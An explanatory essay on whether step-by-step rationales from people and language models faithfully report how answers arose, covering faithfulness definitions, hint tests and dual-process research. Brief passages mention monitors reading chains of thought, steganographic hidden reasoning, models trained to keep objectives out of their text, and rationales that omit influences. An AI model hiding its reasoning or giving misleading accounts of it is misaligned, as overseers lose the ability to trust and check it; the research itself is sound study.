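# Can a written rationale be faithful when the task was solved without deliberation?

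## The question and the case for answering no

A rationale is a written explanation of why a person or a language model gave a particular answer. Judges write rationales for their rulings and doctors for their diagnoses. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write them even when not asked. "Faithful" has several senses, but roughly, a rationale is faithful if it accurately describes how the answer came about. An unfaithful rationale can accompany a correct answer, as when a student copies the answer from a neighbour and then writes a flawless derivation of it.

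Some answers come from deliberation, which means working through explicit intermediate steps, mentally or in writing, but many do not. People recognise a face or a tone of voice, or finish a familiar sum, with no working they could point to, and language models can often reply at once. Yet when asked for reasons afterwards, both tend to give them in steps, as if they had worked the answer out. The question is whether such a rationale can be faithful if there was no stepwise process for it to report.

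### Three examples

Take a short film review: "Slow to get going, but the last half hour is superb and I left the cinema grinning." Almost any reader will take it as positive by the end of the sentence. Pressed for a reason, the reader might write:

> The reviewer complains that the film starts slowly. But "superb" is strong praise, and grinning on the way out means the reviewer enjoyed it. The praise outweighs the complaint, so the review is positive.

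Models write similar rationales. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reproduces the start of a nine-step rationale by the model MiniMax-M2.5, in which the first step is that "slow" is negative. It is not obvious what, if anything, the film rationale reports. The reader may have noted the complaint, then the praise, and then compared them. Or those words may have swayed the judgment all together, and the order appears only in the written account. Or the rationale may describe nothing that happened in the reader, and only give the argument anyone could make for calling the review positive.

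Now add 36 and 59. Many adults get 95 quickly, by a route they would find hard to describe. The rationale they learned at school goes like this:

> 6 and 9 make 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 and 5 and the carried 1 make 9. The answer is 95.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude, Anthropic's own model, describes this same method when asked how it got 95. This claim is more definite than the one in the film case, because the process either included something corresponding to carrying the 1 or didn't.

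The last example is a word problem. A bakery makes 14 trays of 12 rolls. It throws out 18 burnt ones, packs the rest in bags of 6, sells every bag for 4 dollars and then pays 35 dollars for flour. How much money is left?

> 14 × 12 = 168 rolls. 168 − 18 = 150 good rolls. 150 ÷ 6 = 25 bags. 25 × 4 = 100 dollars. 100 − 35 = 65 dollars.

Each of the five calculations needs the result of the one before it, so most people would want to work on paper. If they write the lines as they calculate, the rationale is the working itself more than a report of it. But someone who found 65 in the answer key and filled in the lines afterwards could produce identical text.

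### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers that represent the tokens so far, transforms them and passes the result to the next layer. The top layer's output gives a probability for each token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

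Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point, because writing is the only way for a result from a late layer to get back to an early one. A model that has written "168 rolls" can start its next pass with that number in the input, but one that must reply with only the final figure has to do all five calculations within its layers or find some way around them.

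A direct answer is one that a model gives without first writing any steps. A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write chains of thought by putting a few worked examples, usually eight, in the prompt (the text that the model receives). In their example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model's direct answer was 27. With worked examples to imitate, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

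Developers have since built the habit into the models. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. In the basic recipe that Korbak and colleagues describe, the reward depends on the final answer and not directly on the chain, so training shapes the chain only through its contribution to getting the answer right.

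A rationale can come before or after the answer. Two responses in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adapted from real ones, show both orders. They answer a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning training answered "sugar cube" and then explained, line by line, how a sugar cube fits. A reasoning model went through the lines, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and ended with the coffee bean. Both responses contain a line-by-line rationale, but only the reasoning model's came early enough to affect the answer.

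### Why people read chains of thought as explanations

The main attraction of a chain of thought is that it is in plain English, while the model's underlying computation is very hard to read. According to Anthropic, a model's strategies lie in the billions of computations behind every word it writes, and even its developers cannot make out most of them. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour that suggests how the model might have reached an answer and where it went wrong, though they left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question. People who think out loud over a problem also often, though not always, give some insight into their reasoning, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it natural to hope for the same from models.

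A good deal of research now depends on that hope. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on chains of thought, mostly from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and had a language model sort excerpts by the strength of their claims about the chains. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. A system that estimates the chance of lung cancer from a chest scan is more persuasive if it also writes out how it reached the estimate, and a doctor who trusts the written steps may check only those.

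Chains also have a use in safety research. Korbak and colleagues want automated monitors to read them for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They point out that a chain can be useful for this without being a complete record of the model's reasoning. A monitor only needs the incriminating part to appear in the text, which isn't enough for someone reading the chain as an explanation.

Levy and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), argue that it may be better to treat a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state" than as a message. On that view, the chain is like the beads on an abacus, which are part of the calculation rather than a description of it.

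### The argument from absence

An intuitive answer is one that the solver reaches without deliberation. For a model, it is an answer that the model can already give directly. The film review is the clearest case. If the reader simply took the review as positive, then "the praise outweighs the complaint" describes a weighing that never took place. In general terms:

1. A stepwise rationale is faithful only if a stepwise process produced the answer, with steps that correspond to the written ones.
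2. No stepwise process produces an intuitive answer.
3. So a stepwise rationale for an intuitive answer is unfaithful.

Premise 1 comes close to a standard definition. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the steps in a chain correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model actually uses. If the model took no steps, nothing in a written rationale can correspond to them. A looser definition would weaken the premise.

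The argument depends most on premise 2, that there were no steps of any kind, including steps too quick for a person to notice or steps spread over the layers of a single forward pass. An intuitive answer by definition involves no explicit steps, but that isn't enough to establish the premise. Barez and colleagues make a similar but weaker claim when they contrast how models compute with how they write. They suggest that a model given 24 ÷ 3 does not perform long division. Different components may simultaneously recall the fact, place it in the 8 times table and compute the quotient, and a sequential narrative can capture at most one of these routes. A narrative that captures one route leaves a lot out, but it still describes part of what the model did.

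### The argument from access

Even if the answer 95 did come out of a series of steps, the speaker has to know about those steps to report them faithfully. Someone who gets 95 in an instant may be aware only of the answer, and may describe carrying because they learned it at school, not because they remember doing it. Anthropic raises a similar possibility about Claude. The model may learn to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people have written, but it has to learn to do the sums inside its layers without such guidance. Its explanation could then be the same whatever had happened inside.

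1. A rationale is a faithful report of a process only if the speaker has some access to that process.
2. A speaker can observe an intuitive answer but not the process that led to it.
3. So a rationale for an intuitive answer is not a faithful report, even if the process had steps.

This conclusion implies only that the rationale is a guess, and a guess can be correct. An adult who learned at school to carry digits when adding, and still does it too fast to notice, would describe the process accurately by luck. Whether a lucky match should count as faithful depends on premise 1.

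The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is a claim about what people and models can detect in themselves. This ability comes in degrees. A reader who doesn't know the order in which things happened might still be able to tell that "superb" counted for more than "slow". Requiring complete access would be asking too much. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that people may lack conscious access to some of the factors behind their own decisions, and that listeners do not normally expect an explanation to include every factor.

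### The argument from timing

Some rationales arrive too late to matter. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the term "post-hoc" for reasoning that a model generates after the conclusion is already fixed. Such reasoning does not change the answer, so they see no strong reason to believe that it would be faithful. A firmer version of the thought runs:

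1. An intuitive answer is already settled before the solver writes the rationale.
2. A rationale that comes after the answer is settled plays no part in producing it.
3. A rationale that plays no part in producing an answer is not a faithful account of how the answer came about.
4. So a rationale for an intuitive answer is unfaithful.

Premise 1 is trivial for the sugar cube, where the answer is at the top of the page. For a chain of thought it is a substantial claim, since the answer would have to be fixed inside the model before the model wrote anything. "Settled" also has to mean more than "available". The post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* (2025) gives the example of an excellent mathematics student who knows the answer to an exam problem on sight, but still writes out the derivation and hands in whatever answer it yields. The student's early answer was available but not settled,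 because the derivation still determined the final answer.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which infers whether a rationale is true from what it does. A witness statement can be true even though it played no part in causing the accident it describes. Lanham and colleagues themselves say that a rationale can be post-hoc and still faithful. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist suggests that on a very easy question, the chain of thought and the answer could both report what the model had already worked out in one forward pass, with neither causing the other. Premise 3 would not count such a chain of thought as faithful, because it requires a faithful rationale to be part of the process, as the five lines of the bakery problem are for someone who works them out on paper.

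## What it means for a rationale to be faithful

The conclusion of all three arguments is that the rationale is unfaithful, but researchers use "unfaithful" for several different failings. An argument can show that a rationale has one of these failings without showing that it has the others.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. If developers train an extra component to explain a model's decisions, using explanations written by people as examples, it will learn to produce text that people find convincing, whether or not that text describes how the model made its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation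 may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

The rationales for the film review, the sum and the bakery problem are all plausible, but we can't tell whether they are faithful by reading them more closely. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that explains each output by highlighting words in the input. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. The highlights would help users, because sensible-looking ones go with correct outputs, but they have nothing to do with how the model decided.

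Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of "accurately reflects". They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rate faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, and suggest that a method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions.

### Steps, factors and dependence

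Three properties go by the name of faithfulness, and they need separate names.

A rationale is step-faithful if its steps correspond to steps in the process that produced the answer, though the match does not have to be one to one. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Barez and colleagues ask for a correct "causal abstraction", a simplified model of the computation that gets the causally important parts and their relations right. Someone who works out 14 × 12 by adding 140 and 28 can truthfully write "14 × 12 = 168" as one step, because the process did produce 168 and use it in the next calculation.

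A rationale is factor-faithful if it names the considerations that actually affected the answer, even if it doesn't describe how they did so. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they predict what a model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, they asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. With the original parameter names, Gemma said in 26 of 30 attempts that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the experimenters renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The explanation "The names max and min misled the model" is therefore well supported, although it leaves open what happened between reading the names and writing the 9.

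A rationale can be accurate about the steps a model took without being accurate about the factors that influenced it, and vice versa. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a study by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives some invented chains of thought for a prompt containing the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". One chain credits a dream with the idea of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. The arithmetic may match what the model did, but the idea came from the clue, not a dream. Another chain says only that "the image", meaning the clue, seems to indicate 23, which credits the right source but shows no working.

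The third property is dependence, the degree to which changing the written steps changes the final answer. It concerns the text's effect on the answer, not whether the text is true. Researchers often measure it anyway because they can edit the steps and see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes Lanham and colleagues' measure as a proxy for faithfulness.

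Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, build dependence into the definition. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer. On their account, the information that settles the answer should travel from P to C to A, with no shortcut from P to A. This gives three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who sees only the chain should have little doubt about the answer.
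- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information. Given the chain, the prompt should add almost nothing about what the answer will be.
- **Necessity:** perturbing C changes A, which is dependence.

A chain can meet one condition and fail another. For example, if a hint in the prompt changes the answer but doesn't appear in the chain, the chain fails the completeness condition, even if the answer depends heavily on the chain's text.

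Measures of how much an answer depends on the chain of thought can also disagree with measures of how candid the chain is. Jia and colleagues compared two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. Qwen's chains acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. But when the researchers blocked access to the chain while the models answered, Qwen's answers shifted less than DeepSeek's. A different measure of how much the answer needs the chain, based on how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in it, ranked Qwen higher, so part of the disagreement may come from the measures themselves.

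The opening examples look like this under the three definitions:

| Rationale | Step-faithful? | Factor-faithful? | Does the answer depend on the text? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film review, judged at once | Only if the reader noted the complaint, then the praise, and compared them | Only if the words it cites affected the judgment | No |
| 36 + 59, answered at once | Only if something in the process added 6 and 9 and carried a 1 | Yes, but trivially | No |
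| Bakery, worked out on paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bakery, filled in from the answer key | No | No, it omits the answer key | No |

In the film review row, suppose "slow", "superb" and "grinning" influenced the reader all at once. The rationale is then right about which words counted, but wrong if it means that the reader made two separate observations and then compared them. An experimenter could check which words counted by changing them and asking for a new judgment. Deleting only "superb" might not turn the verdict negative, because "grinning" may be enough to keep it positive, so the experimenter would have to delete both or ask how positive the review is.

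Factor-faithfulness is almost uninformative for the sum, because every digit affects the total whatever the method. The account of carrying is therefore informative only as a claim about steps.

In the bakery problem, the same five lines can be the steps that produced the answer or an explanation added afterwards. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the general point that comparing a model's chain with the correct one cannot distinguish real stepwise reasoning from a post-hoc explanation. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to alter the chain. If someone secretly changes "25 bags" to "24 bags", a solver who is calculating from the page will go on to 96 dollars and finish with 61, while a solver with the answer key will still write 65.

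### Two causal diagrams

To find out directly whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer, researchers would need to know how the model reached it, and for the most part they don't. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist argues that the literature has answered an easier question instead, which is whether the final answer is a function of the chain alone. That amounts to testing this diagram:

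> question → chain of thought → answer

If the diagram is right, corrupting the chain should corrupt the answer. But there is another possibility:

> chain of thought ← prior reasoning → answer

Here the prior reasoning causes both the chain and the answer. Corrupting the chain may then leave the answer unchanged, because the prior reasoning affects the answer directly rather than through the chain.

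The common-cause diagram fits easy questions because a model that can get the answer in a single forward pass doesn't need the written steps and may have the result before it writes anything. The other diagram fits the bakery problem for any model that can't solve it in one pass. Which diagram applies therefore depends on both the model and the question. A larger model can answer more questions in one pass, and nostalgebraist offers this as a reason why Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' answers depended less on the written steps.

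A chain can therefore be a true report even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Under the common-cause diagram, the chain could accurately transcribe the prior reasoning and still have no influence on the answer. The same can happen when a model has more than one route to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after the line "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its chain. They suggest that a model may recall the fact and calculate the root at the same time, so that one route takes over when the other fails. The deleted line could therefore have described a route the model was using.

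Dependence isn't sufficient for faithfulness either. A model could use steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. In nostalgebraist's example, the chain appears to argue from B to A, but a concealed argument from C in the same text leads the model to A. The answer depends on the text, but not for the reasons a reader finds there. A more ordinary problem is that edited chains can be unlike anything the model would write. Barez and colleagues warn that the answer may then change because the text is strange, not because the edited step mattered.

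The post illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. A psychologist asks which language people most commonly speak in Paris, then switches on a machine that takes over the subject's voice. The subject hears himself say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the language most commonly spoken in Paris is, but the machine lets go before the last word and he has to supply it. He can say "Italian", which is consistent but false, or "French", which is true but contradicts what he seems to have just said. If he says "French", the psychologist records him as unfaithful. According to nostalgebraist, researchers put models in this position when they insert mistakes into a chain of thought on an easy question.

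The example shows why a low dependence score is weak evidence that the original explanation was false, but it gives no reason to think the explanation true. Edits to the chain also cannot rule out a further diagram, in which the prior reasoning settles the answer and the model then composes a chain from the answer alone. The person with the bakery answer key does this. In the Paris case, the subject would presumably have said something true if left alone ("Paris is in France, and people there speak French"), but that doesn't settle whether he got to "French" that way or just remembered it.

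### When a rationale leaves something out

A rationale can fail by describing something that did not happen or by leaving out something that did. Researchers disagree about whether such omissions should be called "unfaithful".

In the original 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to be sound (correct as reasoning), causally relevant and complete. A chain whose steps affect the answer counts as "causal", but it is not faithful if it omits other factors that affected the answer. They expect such omissions to be routine because a chain follows at most one of a model's parallel routes, and they conclude that a chain of thought is not by itself an explanation of the computation. Requiring soundness was odd, because an accurate report of a bad inference would then be unfaithful. In the 2026 revision, they relax this requirement, noting that a model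 can itself reason incorrectly, and require completeness only for the critical causes.

Their example of a missing cause involves a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model correctly finds the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If someone then adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, the model may go through the same derivation but write 32 at the end, without ever mentioning the line. Researchers use hint tests to look for this pattern on a large scale. They put a cue to an answer in the prompt and check whether the model follows it and says so.

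Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a report that omits a hint may just be incomplete. Any short verbal account of a computation spread across a whole network has to compress it, so a missing hint does not show that the account is wrong.

The experimenters first reproduced the usual result. Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answered multi-step questions from three datasets, first without a hint and then with one that always pointed away from the model's original choice. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a line of metadata containing an answer, or black squares marking an option. The experimenters kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and a judge model checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, the test flagged at least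 80% of these chains as unfaithful.

They then put the flagged chains through two other tests:

- **Filler tokens:** replace the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain counts as faithful.
- **Unlearning:** train the model to forget one written step at a time, and ask for a direct answer. If forgetting any step changes the answer, the chain counts as faithful. The test works only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain.

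The filler test reclassified more than 20% of the flagged chains as faithful in many settings, and 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. The figure reached 72% with larger models. The unlearning test reclassified at least half of the chains it could assess for Llama-3.2-3B, on every dataset and with every hint. The two tests often gave different results. Gemma-3-4b did better on the filler test and worse on unlearning.

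These are substantial shares, but both tests measure dependence, or something close to it, by checking whether the content of the chain matters to the answer. They do not show that the reclassified chains are true reports. In a further experiment, Zaman and Srivastava come closer to explaining what happens by splitting the hint's effect in two. For the direct effect, they add the hint to the prompt, keep the chain the model wrote without it, and measure how much the probability of the hinted answer rises. For the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the prompt and insert the chain the model wrote with the hint. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. So the hint can shape the argument, and the argument can then push the model towards the answer. Such a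 chain would be part of the real process but would still leave out why the model argued for that option.

Their remaining evidence is a measure called faithful@k. If silence is due to compression, they reason, then a model that gets more attempts should sometimes mention the hint. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. If n responses remain and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k random picks mentions it is

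> faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The average over questions is the score. With the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference to the small models.

This result is weaker than it looks. The score can only rise with k, and it rises fast. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the score would already be about 0.89 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava respond to the worry that they are picking out lucky runs by arguing that luck would produce similar growth for every type of hint. But a mention rate near zero would also produce a nearly flat curve. Their judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it credited with mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the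 real mentions. They repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains without any hint words and got the same findings, but they did not repeat the faithful@k test this way. Faithful@k also has limited use for a person who reads only one chain, because they learn nothing from a mention in another.

Zaman and Srivastava are nevertheless right that a hint test cannot show that the written steps are false, only that they leave out something that affected the answer. Experimenters compare responses with and without the hint, so they know that it changed the answer. A rationale that omits the hint is therefore not factor-faithful on that point, even if every line in it is true. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the test is a useful measure of whether a known influence appears in a model's rationale. Barez and colleagues now grant that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that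 any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

The revised paper also grades failures by how misleading they are. It calls a chain that rationalises a biased answer "actively misleading", and one that hides a shortcut "lossy, not false". It classes Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 as a hidden shortcut, which seems generous. Describing only the carrying is lossy if the model carried a 1 and also used a shortcut, but false if nothing in the model corresponds to carrying.

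People also leave things out of their explanations, and nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect more of a model. Barez and colleagues answer that people can check human testimony in critical fields against documents, that training can teach a model to keep its objectives out of its text, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways they may not inspect a person's thoughts. These are good reasons to want fuller reports from models, but they don't affect whether a partial report is true.

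### Absence and timing under each definition

The argument from absence started from the premise that a stepwise rationale is faithful only if a stepwise process produced the answer. This is true by definition for step-faithfulness but false for factor-faithfulness, because a reader can correctly cite "superb" and "grinning" even if the judgment had no steps. So if intuitive answers have no steps, the film rationale misdescribes the process, but it may still cite the right words.

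The argument from timing requires the premise that a rationale is not a faithful account of an answer it played no part in producing. If "faithful" means that the answer depends on the text, this premise is also true by definition, and the argument shows only that the text did not help produce the answer. The common-cause diagram is a counterexample to the premise under the other two senses of "faithful".

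Writing a rationale after the answer is settled does remove a safeguard, though. When the working is done on the page, the text is the process, so it has little room to misreport it. A later rationale can be accurate only through some access to what happened or by luck.

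## What counts as solving a task without deliberation

The three arguments apply only to intuitive answers, so using them requires a way to identify those answers. Speed is an unreliable guide, because a person can hurry through explicit steps in a couple of seconds, and someone whose mind wanders can take a minute to give an intuitive answer. Psychologists have long argued about where intuition ends and deliberation begins, and one of their experimental designs can also be used with language models.

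### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

According to dual-process theories, people reach judgments through two kinds of processing, one roughly intuitive and the other reflective. Many readers know them as System 1 and System 2 from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" because "System 1" wrongly suggests that intuition is a single system in the brain rather than many different processes.

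Evans and Stanovich distinguish the two types by their reliance on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it, such as the 168 rolls in the bakery problem. Type 2 processing needs working memory and involves "cognitive decoupling", which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. Type 1 processing makes minimal demands on working memory and is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears. The other familiar contrasts (fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, parallel and serial) are typical of the two types but do not define them. Evans and Stanovich consider it a fallacy to infer Type 1 processing from a fast answer, and also to assume that Type 1 processing is always responsible for errors. By their definition, the bakery problem requires Type 2 processing, but recognising a face does not. Adding 36 and 59 may or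 may not require it, depending on whether the person has to keep the carried 1 in mind.

Evans and Stanovich call their view of how the two types interact default-interventionist. Type 1 processing quickly supplies a default answer, and Type 2 processing may then check and replace it. In the standard illustration, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People are more likely to check their first answer when a problem is hard or new and they care about the result, and less likely when that answer feels right, even on tasks where the feeling is unrelated to accuracy.

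Some of the evidence comes from syllogisms, short arguments that people have to judge as valid or invalid. In three experiments from 1983 that Evans and Stanovich summarise, people wrongly accepted 71% of invalid arguments with a believable conclusion, but only 10% of those with an unbelievable one. Time pressure or a second task that occupies working memory makes this belief bias stronger and logical accuracy worse. This suggests that responding to logic draws on working memory and responding to belief does not, because if these obstacles only made the problems harder, people should guess more, and both logic and belief should matter less.

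Evans and Stanovich observe that most people who answer such problems correctly can explain their reasoning, but that nobody they know of has given belief bias, or another established bias, as the reason for a wrong answer. In a related puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, many people simply pick the cards that the rule mentions, and then defend the choice by appealing to the logic of the task.

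### Answering the same problem twice

If the default-interventionist account is right, people who solve a problem that has a tempting wrong answer should usually get it wrong first and then correct themselves. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this in *Fast logic?* with four online experiments involving 419 people.

Each person got eight problems about proportions and eight syllogisms. In a typical proportion problem, a study contains 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers, and one participant, drawn at random, is strong. Is this participant more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? The stereotype suggests a boxer, but Bago and De Neys count "engineer" as correct because engineers so heavily outnumber boxers. A comparable syllogism is "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. In half the problems,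 including these two, the tempting answer was wrong. In the other half, which served as controls, it was correct.

People first gave whatever answer came to mind and rated their confidence in it. Then they saw the problem again and could think for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. The experiments differed in how they discouraged deliberation at the first answer:

- Experiment 1 relied on instructions to answer at once.
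- Experiment 2 added a deadline of 3 seconds. A separate group had needed 2.9 seconds for the proportion problems and 2.6 for the syllogisms just to read the question and click on something.
- Experiment 3 had no deadline, but people had to remember a pattern of four dots in a 3 × 3 grid while they gave the first answer.
- Experiment 4 combined the deadline with the dots, and kept the dots in place for the final answer too.

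Averaged over the four experiments, the results on the conflict problems were:

| First answer, then final answer | Proportions | Syllogisms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Correct, then correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common outcome was to be wrong both times, which fits the default-interventionist account. But most of the correct final answers (74.8% on the proportion problems and 87.6% on the syllogisms) had been correct the first time. Adding the deadline and the dots did not make it less common to be right both times. With instructions alone, people were right both times on 27% of proportion problems and 35% of syllogisms, compared with 33% and 50% when the deadline and the dots were added.

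Since there were only two options, some of the early successes could be lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys reply that people did much better on the control problems, that each person tended to show the same pattern across conflict problems, and that people whose first and final answers were both right were highly confident. This is convincing for the proportion problems, where over 90% of first answers to the controls were correct. On the syllogisms the figure was about 77%, which leaves more room for guesses that people then stuck to.

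It is also hard to be sure that nobody deliberated. The 3 seconds began when the last line of the problem appeared. By then people had had 4 seconds with the first two lines, and a quick reasoner could have started combining the premises of a syllogism. The dots make this less likely but don't rule it out. De Neys later conceded that dual-process theory doesn't specify a number of seconds or an amount of memory load that marks where intuition ends.

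Despite these doubts, the experiments are good evidence that people can solve a reasoning problem correctly without deliberating. The results don't show that people carry out the usual reasoning at high speed, and Bago and De Neys explicitly decline to claim this. They compare the quick answer to recognising a name on a list, which people can often do when they couldn't have recalled the name. Similarly, a quick reasoner may recognise that the stereotype is a poor guide without being able to say which principle it violates.

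### Logical intuitions

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) develops these findings into a general account, whose main claim is that intuition can supply both the tempting answer and the correct one. Deliberation still helps somewhat. In a large study that De Neys cites, constraints such as time pressure lowered accuracy on a range of classic problems from 62% to 52%, so most of the accuracy remained.

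De Neys also has a theoretical reason for the claim. Suppose only deliberation could produce "engineer". To notice that "boxer" conflicts with it, a person would already have to have deliberated, so a conflict with the correct answer could never be what prompts them to start. If both answers come to mind intuitively, the conflict between them can do the prompting. De Neys gives each intuition a strength between 0 and 1 and defines uncertainty as

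> U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths. A person begins to deliberate when U passes a threshold and stops when it falls below it again. Take a threshold of 0.7 (the numbers here are only for illustration). Someone with "boxer" at 0.9 and "engineer" at 0.3 has U = 0.4, and gives the wrong answer with a slight doubt. Someone with 0.6 and 0.5 has U = 0.9, and stops to think. Someone with 0.2 and 0.9 has U = 0.3, and is right at once. De Neys calls the formula a likely oversimplification, since two faint intuitions of equal strength produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones.

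The confidence ratings from the 2017 experiments fit the idea that both answers are present. On a 100-point scale, people who were right both times were 5 to 7 points less confident in their first answer than people who got the control problems right. Those who switched from right to wrong were 21 to 25 points less confident.

De Neys proposes that logical intuitions come from practice. On this view, children learn about ratios at school and use them until the right response comes automatically. De Neys admits that there is little direct evidence for this so far, although some training studies look promising. Thompson and colleagues (2018) found a difference between people that is consistent with this proposal. For reasoners of high cognitive capacity, statistical information interfered with judgments they were supposed to base on beliefs, which suggests that probabilities may be more intuitive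 to them than stereotypes.

De Neys describes a later study in which people could usually justify a correct answer that they gave after deliberating, but often struggled to justify the same answer when it was their first response. He also points out that people can deliberate to find an argument for an intuition they already have. So a person may answer without deliberating and still deliberate to write the rationale, which will then contain real steps that did not lead to the answer.

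Quick judgments of validity may rely on surface features that usually accompany valid arguments, rather than on validity itself. If so, the rationale "the conclusion follows from the premises" could correctly justify the answer but be wrong about how it was reached.

### Objections to the two types

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, reject the division of judgments into two types, partly because, they argue, the features attributed to each type don't come in two fixed sets. Dual-process theorists have described intuition as associative, quick, unconscious, effortless, heuristic and error-prone, and deliberation as the opposite on all six counts. Six either-or features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only two should occur if this description is right. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer say that nobody has seriously tested this.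 They add that features such as speed and effort vary continuously, and that dual-process theorists have not said where to divide them.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) make the same complaint in *The Mythical Number Two*. The post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays their analysis of the bat-and-ball puzzle. The first answer, 10 cents, is uncontrollable, because no known manipulation gets people to come up with 8 or 13 cents instead. But it is also intentional, because people don't come up with an answer unless they are trying to solve the puzzle. The usual lists would put lack of control under Type 1 and intention under Type 2.

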